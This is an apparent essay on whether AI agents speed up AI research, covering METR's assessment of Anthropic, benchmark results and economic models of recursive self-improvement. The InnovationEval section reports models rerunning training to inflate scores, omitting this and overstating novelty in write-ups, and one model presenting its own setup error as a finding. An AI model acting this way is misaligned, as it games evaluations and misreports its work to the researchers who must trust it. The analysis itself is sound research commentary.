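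### Who benefits from the claim

AI companies have an interest in seeming to improve quickly. Anthropic's valuation depends on what investors expect its future models to earn, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR's report came out in the same month as Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. OpenAI's finance chief has reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about how much customers can get done with its products. Readers have reason to discount figures that a company chose and published itself, especially when they measure effort.

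But this doesn't explain why Anthropic gave the public a less dramatic impression in August than its private estimate would have. A company that wants to look careful, or to avoid reaching its own threshold, has a reason to keep the number down. Both incentives affect the same figures, and it's hard to know which is stronger in a given case.

METR has less at stake. It took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic before or during this work and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power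 between capabilities and safety.

The redactions are the bigger problem. Anthropic says they protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that they make METR's work harder to check. The explanation is believable, since competitors would want a working method for speeding up research. It also means that the stronger Anthropic's evidence of acceleration is, the less of it the public is likely to see. METR published a table describing what it had to leave out, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let people independent of both the company and METR read the full report.

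## What AI agents achieve when tested on AI research

Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about what happens inside the company, but several groups have tested agents on AI research and published the results. The tests are far smaller than frontier research projects, and they differ in how fully people define the problem beforehand. In some, agents try to cut the training time of a known model, while in others they try to answer a question that has no agreed measure of success. Agents do much better at the first kind.

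### Speeding up a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR used the contest to compare how much progress agents and human researchers make on a given budget. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which both would make equal progress, and the agent is better value only below that budget. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, and METR uses a very rough figure of $2,500.

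METR then ran agents six times, starting from a version of the code that took 85.56 seconds to train. It spent more than $10,000 and estimated horizons of between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured their final code again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to cutting the training time by about 1.2%, or one second.

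For comparison, a 31-fold speedup takes about 340 successive improvements of 1%. If each had cost $2,500 in human labour, the whole contest would have cost roughly $850,000 in labour.

The agents' setup was wasteful, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup would make the same gains cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the agents' best speedup. The estimate of the human cost is also uncertain, because it depends mainly on what two contributors remembered and on how one values their time.

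### Why agents start well and stall

METR explains these results with what it calls the apple-picking model. Agents pick apples cheaply and faster than people do, but they can reach only the low branches, while people can also reach the higher ones. Once agents have stripped the low branches, adding more agents achieves very little.

Suppose that all the improvements within an agent's reach would speed up training by 1.6%, and that each $1,000 of agent work finds half of what is left. People gain 1% for every $2,500, however much they have already done. (The agent's numbers are invented.)

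| Amount spent | Gain from the agent alone | Gain from people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| $4,000 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| $10,000 | 1.6% | 4.0% |

This agent's expenditure horizon is about $3,700, but a sensible buyer would switch to people earlier, because the third $1,000 buys a gain of 0.2% from the agent and 0.4% from people. The first $2,000 spent on the agent buys a gain of 1.2%, which would have cost $3,000 in human labour, so a buyer who stops there saves $1,000.

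The model also explains why an agent that beats people on a $1,000 budget doesn't produce ten times the gain when run ten times, because later runs start from code that an agent has already improved. In the model, earlier human work doesn't reduce an agent's gains in this way, so agents should look best on problems that people have worked on for years and agents have barely touched. A new AI model that can find harder improvements should bring another burst of gains, followed by another stall.

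Most of the gains may come from ideas that aren't very original, though. METR sorted the speedrun's records by how original the ideas were, with help from Claude Code. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for roughly a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ones for only about 1.5-fold. One record got 30% faster mostly by adopting a newly released software library. An agent that never had a deep idea could have contributed a lot to this contest, as long as others kept writing the libraries. Deep ideas can matter more elsewhere, however. The Muon optimizer, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, began in the speedrun and later helped train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

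Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four shallow or moderate. That is weak evidence of a limit on agents, because four recent human records picked at random would have similar ratings. One of the agents also found that one of the code's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

Agents' progress may not always level off before people's does. If agents' returns stopped shrinking faster than people's, agents could be better value at any budget. METR notes that if this were true of all frontier AI research, it would meet many companies' definitions of automated AI research.

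### Beating researchers when success has a score

Agents have beaten human experts on several research tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three examples from 2026: speeding up NanoGPT training, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and improving the software that runs automated experiments. In the second, by Wen and colleagues, several agents worked in parallel and were scored on the stronger model's performance. The agents did better than people in a limited comparison. METR cautions that reports like these favour successes, which makes it hard to know how often agents would do as well.

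On tasks like these, an agent can try a method, see whether the score rises, and try another. That is useful for anything a company can measure, but these tasks don't test how well agents would notice a problem that nobody has described yet.

Agents can also be good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight unpublished research problems, with up to 40 hours of H100 time per attempt. A separate coding agent wrote all the code, so the models only had to design experiments and interpret the results. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by a human expert, with 24 experts taking part and at least two working on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Its advantage in computing power was estimated at 2.3 times, but could be small, since the 95% interval runs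 from 1.15 to 4.37.

This is strong evidence against the simple view that agents can write code but have no research judgement. The trend over time is harder to interpret. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But Sherburn finds that final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Models seem to be getting much quicker at reaching a given result while the best result they can reach improves at the old pace, which fits the apple-picking model fairly well.

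### Inventing a training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents have to improve a score by inventing something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which models try to match a discovery they haven't seen. That discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

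On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and left out the illegitimate part of Sol's improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The illegitimate part came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Training is partly random, so if scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts contain evidence that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention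 its own. Both write-ups also presented the methods as newer than they were.

So a researcher who used these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time saved. Checking takes longer when an agent has left out information that would make a reader suspicious.

By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. Astra didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of these models matched the original result.

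This is more surprising than the failure to invent SDPO, because an agent that knows the answer needs no original idea. It still has to get the method working and decide whether a bad result comes from the method or the code, and Fable 5.1 apparently gave up on a method that works.

Epoch AI also held the agents to a demanding human standard by comparing them with one successful paper. Many people who set out to invent a training method produce nothing worth publishing, and a typical expert with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. The results are good evidence that agents can't yet produce such discoveries on demand, but they don't measure how far agents lag behind an average researcher.

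### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues used no score in their own test. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing that study.

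Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model use, GPUs and the open web. The original authors then graded its papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did almost all of the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU servers that kept crashing, and the researchers had to fix only one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

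Their research judgement was much worse. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Each agent finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

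A copy of the model reviewed each draft, seeing only the paper itself, and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that tool alone.

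Kirgis and colleagues see some potential in these reviews. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better research. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Perhaps the agents had less reason to cheat because a paper has no single number to raise, though two papers are too few to know.

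Two papers are also too few to say how often agents would fail at this kind of work. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the project's leaders are known for a particular position in the debate over recursive self-improvement. Still, bias can't easily explain the low grades, since the agents' own reviewer found many of the same faults. Blind review would have had its own problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

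### Choosing and judging

An AI company could compensate for agents' poor judgement by having them write many proposals and using a model to pick the best, if models were good at picking. People find this hard too. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, so experts' verdicts are an inconsistent standard for training or testing a model.

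In Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

The best model in *TasteVal* designed experiments well, but it was given a fixed problem, saw each result before choosing the next experiment, and was graded by a final score. A company deciding which projects should get its computing power, by contrast, has to judge ideas before anyone has tried them.

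In its November update, METR tested models on checkable tasks and on tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks to its time-horizon measure and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. On the original measure, the time horizon had doubled about every four months.

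Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own job, its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. So models are improving at this work too, but METR's Matt Putz expects that it will stay hard to establish trends for tasks whose results are hard to verify.

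The exponential trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly solid for the tasks it covers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

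Equal percentage increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it is less of a problem for recent models, whose time horizons are well past 30 minutes.

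Horizons measured on tidy tasks are also a poor guide to performance on untidy ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieve on real internal work.

AI agents can mistake flaws in their own experiments for findings, as one did in Epoch AI's test on its own work. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran and the results included no warning that they were meaningless, so to catch the mistake, a person would have had to be suspicious of how many answers were missing.

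### Newer models and human partners

None of the agents in the speedrun or the shadow evaluations used the best models available now. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models. Results for one model can go out of date quickly. On the speedrun, expenditure horizons rose from zero with GPT-5 to thousands of dollars with GPT-5.5.

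Newer models have had mixed results in the available tests. Opus 5.5 did very well on *TasteVal* but was only borderline at designing evaluations. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents get 12 hours and H100 chips, and they choose their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the benchmark's target.

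Researchers can't measure how much has changed just by rerunning the old tests, because once a paper is public, later models may learn its contents in training, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did with SDPO. One of the two shadow-evaluation papers is now public too. Testing each new generation of models is slow and expensive because it requires new unpublished questions and experts willing to grade the answers.

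A bigger uncertainty is how much frontier progress depends on the work that agents do badly. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it requires open-ended research and how much only requires improving well-defined measures. AI as Normal Technology expects agents to speed up the well-defined part, such as making models more efficient, but doubts that this will lead to broad recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, the agents' weaknesses matter less. The speedrun's history gives this view some support because modest ideas produced most of the gains, but the speedrun has a fixed target, which makes it much better defined than most research.

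The tests also left agents to work mostly alone, whereas people at AI companies work with them, which could make a large difference. Someone who checked on the personas agent after five hours could have told it not to drop its other ideas yet, and the agent would still have done all the engineering. People could also take over once further work by an agent stops improving its results, as in the apple-picking example.

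But adding a person doesn't always help. The developers in METR's first trial took longer when they could use AI, and anyone who trusted the InnovationEval write-ups would have spent time on methods that didn't work. METR would like to see an experiment comparing people improving the same code with and without agents, though it expects this to be hard to organise. Such an experiment would show whether a human and an agent together can get past the point where the agent stalls, and how much of the saving remains after the human checks the agent's work.

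## Whether faster research leads to accelerating progress

If agents let researchers do twice as much and nothing else changed, AI progress might settle at a somewhat faster pace. If every improvement also made the agents better at finding the next one, progress could keep speeding up even with the same chips and staff. The outcome depends mainly on how much researchers need computing power for their experiments and how quickly good ideas run out.

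### Where progress comes from

The fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute is easiest to split into its sources by counting doublings, because doublings of training computing power and of software efficiency add together. Computing power grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, and software efficiency grows threefold, or 1.6, so software accounts for 41% of the total doublings.

Software's real share is uncertain because estimates of software progress differ so much. Cunningham and colleagues list several, some of which cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The last two columns assume that the computing power used for training grows fivefold.

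| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Software's share of growth | Speedup in software needed to double total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 20% | 6.0 times |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 36% | 3.8 times |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 41% | 3.5 times |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 44% | 3.3 times |
| 10-fold | All of model development | 59% | 2.7 times |

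Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, fifteenfold growth in a year adds nearly 18 points, about 10 from computing power and 7 from software. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Growth in time horizons shows a similar split. METR found that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines this with an estimate that 46% of the growth came from software. Software alone would then have doubled time horizons about every nine months.

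Progress can speed up even if AI does none of the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. An unusually large training run can also speed up progress temporarily. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests this as one explanation for Mythos Preview's performance. The model cost about five times more than earlier models, so it may be about five times as large. Using five times more computing power for training adds about 10 points, but a company that uses a year's growth in computing power in one step can't do so again the next quarter.

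A chip shortage would have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. If training computing power grew only that fast, software progress would have to speed up by between 18% (if software now improves tenfold a year) and 38% (if it improves threefold) to keep their combined growth at today's rate. Epoch AI has more recently estimated that chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the range would be 30% to 63%. Some of the benefit of AI research could therefore go toward offsetting slower growth in computing power.

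### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has made Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, as METR's estimate roughly suggests, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra calculates the size of that speedup.

Suppose software normally supplies 60 of every 100 units of growth and computing power supplies the other 40. For growth to double to 200 units while computing power still supplies 40, software has to supply 160, or 2.67 times as much as before. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3.

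Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment computing power. If experiment computing power stays on its usual path, making software progress 2.67 times as fast requires about 7 times as much labour (2.67²). Cotra allows for more uncertainty and gives a range of 4 to 9 times.

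Cotra's final guess is nearer 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for ideas getting harder to find. A company that goes through ideas faster must also increase its research effort faster to maintain the new pace.

How much this adds depends heavily on how long the faster pace has lasted. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has had to triple every year to keep software progress steady. On that assumption, a month at 2.67 times the normal pace uses up an extra 1.67 months' worth of ideas, and the next improvement takes 16% more research effort. If labour has to supply all of that extra effort, the amount needed rises by 36%, from 7.1 to 9.7 times the normal amount. After three months, it would be about 18 times the normal amount. So Cotra's allowance is too small if Anthropic has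 been working at twice its old pace for most of 2026, and about right if it only recently reached that pace.

Cotra compares ten times the labour to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls, but METR put little weight on those answers.

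Small errors in METR's estimate produce large errors in the amount of labour it implies. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and the implied labour varies enormously between those values, even before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace, relative to normal | Labour needed if software normally supplies 60% of growth | Labour needed if it supplies 40% |
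|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 2 times | 7.1 times | 12 times |
| 3 times | 19 times | 36 times |

The equal weights are also a guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight is a third rather than a half, doubling overall progress takes 19 times the labour. Under Greenblatt's rule, which Kwa used, it takes only 3.5 times the labour.

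*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers what ten times as many researchers might find. It starts from a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that human researchers make a given amount of computing power go about four times as far each year. In the essay's best case, which it calls unlikely, automated researchers would raise this to 40 times. That is 5.3 doublings a year instead of 2, so software progress would be 2.7 times as fast, almost exactly the speedup needed to double overall progress. The essay's more cautious cases, eightfold and 4.8-fold gains, would make software progress only 1.5 and 1.1 times as fast.

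### Waiting for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. At lower elasticities, extra labour soon stops helping. This table shows how much software progress speeds up when labour increases but computing power for experiments stays the same, with the two given equal weights at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
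|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the speedup is 2/(1 + 1/L), where L is the amount of labour relative to before. The same formula applies to a project that spends half its time on work and half waiting for experiments. Even if the work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

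In that case, no amount of AI labour could have doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Software progress would at most double, and if software normally accounts for 60% of growth, the overall pace would rise to at most 1.6 times normal. So if AI did cause a doubling, either labour can replace experiments more easily than this or experiments matter less than labour. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, is compatible with an elasticity of 0.5.

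Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have bought much more computing power per employee as a result.

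Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which suggests that companies can readily substitute one for the other. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment of a useful size needed more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

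The data are too weak to choose between these answers. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of possible frontier experiments in advance. But Epoch AI has estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The high estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices, and it falls to 0.89 when they use a different method.

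In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop runs as soon as the answer is clear, and work more on prompting and other methods that need little computing power. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

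Small experiments help less if frontier models keep growing, since a test on a very small model may reveal little about a very large one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of full size makes research more productive but doesn't change whether it can keep accelerating. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

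Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments that would settle the matter more directly. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A less expensive option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. OpenAI has already made this kind of choice, and the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That suggests OpenAI considers agents a good use of chips, but it didn't disclose the starting share, which may have been tiny.

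### When one improvement pays for the next

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. A large speedup today will compound only if each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Economists describe this with an equation for the production of ideas. If A is software efficiency and R is research effort, then

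growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

The constant δ sets the overall scale. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Software efficiency, A, grows at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort, R, equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can estimate r from any period of steady progress.

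If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1, which means that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

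If r = 2, a company that has done 100 units of research in its history needs a total of 141 to double its efficiency, so it has to do 41 more. The next doubling requires a total of 200, or another 59 units, but the company now has twice as many AI researchers and finishes in 71% of the time the first doubling took. If r = 0.7, the first doubling requires 169 more units and the second another 455, so the second takes 35% longer even with twice as many researchers.

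Eth and Davidson use an example in which the first doubling takes a month. The table applies their method, which ignores duplicated work.

| r | Time each doubling takes, relative to the one before | Complete doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.71 | Unlimited, within 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | Unlimited, within 2.7 months |

Unlimited progress is impossible, so r would have to fall eventually. Eth and Davidson argue that it could stay above 1 for a long time, because today's models seem far from the physical limits. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers were already training models with nearly 10²⁶ by early 2025. That suggests learning could become much more efficient, though it doesn't show that researchers could find the improvements quickly.

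Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Five doublings in a year is a 32-fold gain, more than the fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute from chips and software together. Progress would later slow down, but by then AI that can already do all AI research would have become far more efficient.

### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them calculated by Epoch AI.

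| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Image recognition is the most relevant field in the table, but its estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4.

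Eth and Davidson then raise these figures, because the figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training and improvements that let models do new things. They think each of these two kinds of improvement could as much as double r. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

But computing power grew in all of these fields, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their range to 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration at 30% to 60% if AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene to slow it.

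The adjustments are large and mostly based on judgement, so we can conclude little more from the final range than that r could be above or below 1. The image recognition estimate also uses the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research effort, and it measures training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use a model after training. One OpenAI analysis of image recognition found that the two kinds of efficiency grew at nearly the same rate, which is somewhat reassuring, but frontier language models may be different.

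### Newer estimates

Tadepalli objects to a more basic assumption in the standard equation, that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead requires AI to improve in two ways at once. AI has to do more research per chip on the tasks it can already handle, or there will be too few AI researchers. It also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or the people doing them will slow down the whole process.

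Each requirement has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for research per chip, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research has produced barely more than one doubling of efficiency. The estimate of r for taking over human tasks is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of cases, a figure the paper stresses is not the probability that this will happen.

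The estimate of 3.45 is probably too optimistic. It rests on a calculation that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and that METR's 96 tasks have the same mix of lengths as AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed because of poor judgement, which a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily fix.

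The estimate of research per chip is even more important, because it was the lower of the two in 80% of the random draws. It combines sources with very different results. One, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, implies that software efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Another finds that nearly all the measured gains from 2012 to 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and that efficiency grew only about 9% a year without them. If the second is right, a company that stopped adding computing power would soon run out of software gains as well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to larger scale because computing power was growing, and that they would have had more reason to look for other methods if the number of chips had been fixed.

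Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, which is one of the most likely bottlenecks. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient, so it can't represent an acceleration driven by exceptional judgement.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result by connecting r, which they take to be 1, to the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score, so progress sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15% (1/0.065). They estimate the actual increase by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not speed up Anthropic's researchers and that models scoring 16 points higher made them four times as productive. This gives about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though they think the fourfold gain is probably too high.

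Cotra's tenfold speedup doesn't change this by itself. If labour has half the weight in research, ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 3.2, or about 7% for each of the 16 points. But the threshold depends on r. Ho and Whitfill, whose work Tadepalli cites, estimated r at 1.89 for language models. That would lower the threshold to about 8%, so the original 9% would be enough. The gain per point can also have risen recently without this being visible in an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to keep growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

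### Training time, data and restrictions

Even very fast researchers may have to wait months for a new model to finish training. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. Companies would have to use part of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third as long and uses ten times as much effective compute. Davidson estimates that the need to train new models would make the period between fully automated research and superhuman AI one to three times as long. So training time would probably delay an acceleration without preventing it, unless useful runs can't get much shorter.

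Better data may account for much of what looks like progress in algorithms. Beren Millidge, a researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that it accounts for most of this apparent progress. Filtering the text used in pretraining probably gives a one-time gain, but AI can help build practice environments for later training, such as programming exercises, so this kind of data could grow along with the AI workforce. Data from the physical world is harder to speed up, because even an AI researcher can't collect a year of recordings from factory robots in a day.

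That limit could also keep an acceleration inside the AI companies. Toner and colleagues report that some participants at a Center for Security and Emerging Technology workshop thought an AI able to automate AI research would obviously be good at many other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. An AI that learns from few examples and can practise in simulation would spread to other work much faster.

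Safety rules can slow research too. OpenAI lost little at first when it restricted work on Astra, because other models could use most of the freed chips. A rule requiring people to check important results would have a bigger effect as agents got faster. If human review takes 5% of a project's original time and can't be sped up, research can't become more than 20 times as fast, however good the agents are. That limit hardly matters when research runs at twice its normal pace, but it would greatly constrain an intelligence explosion.

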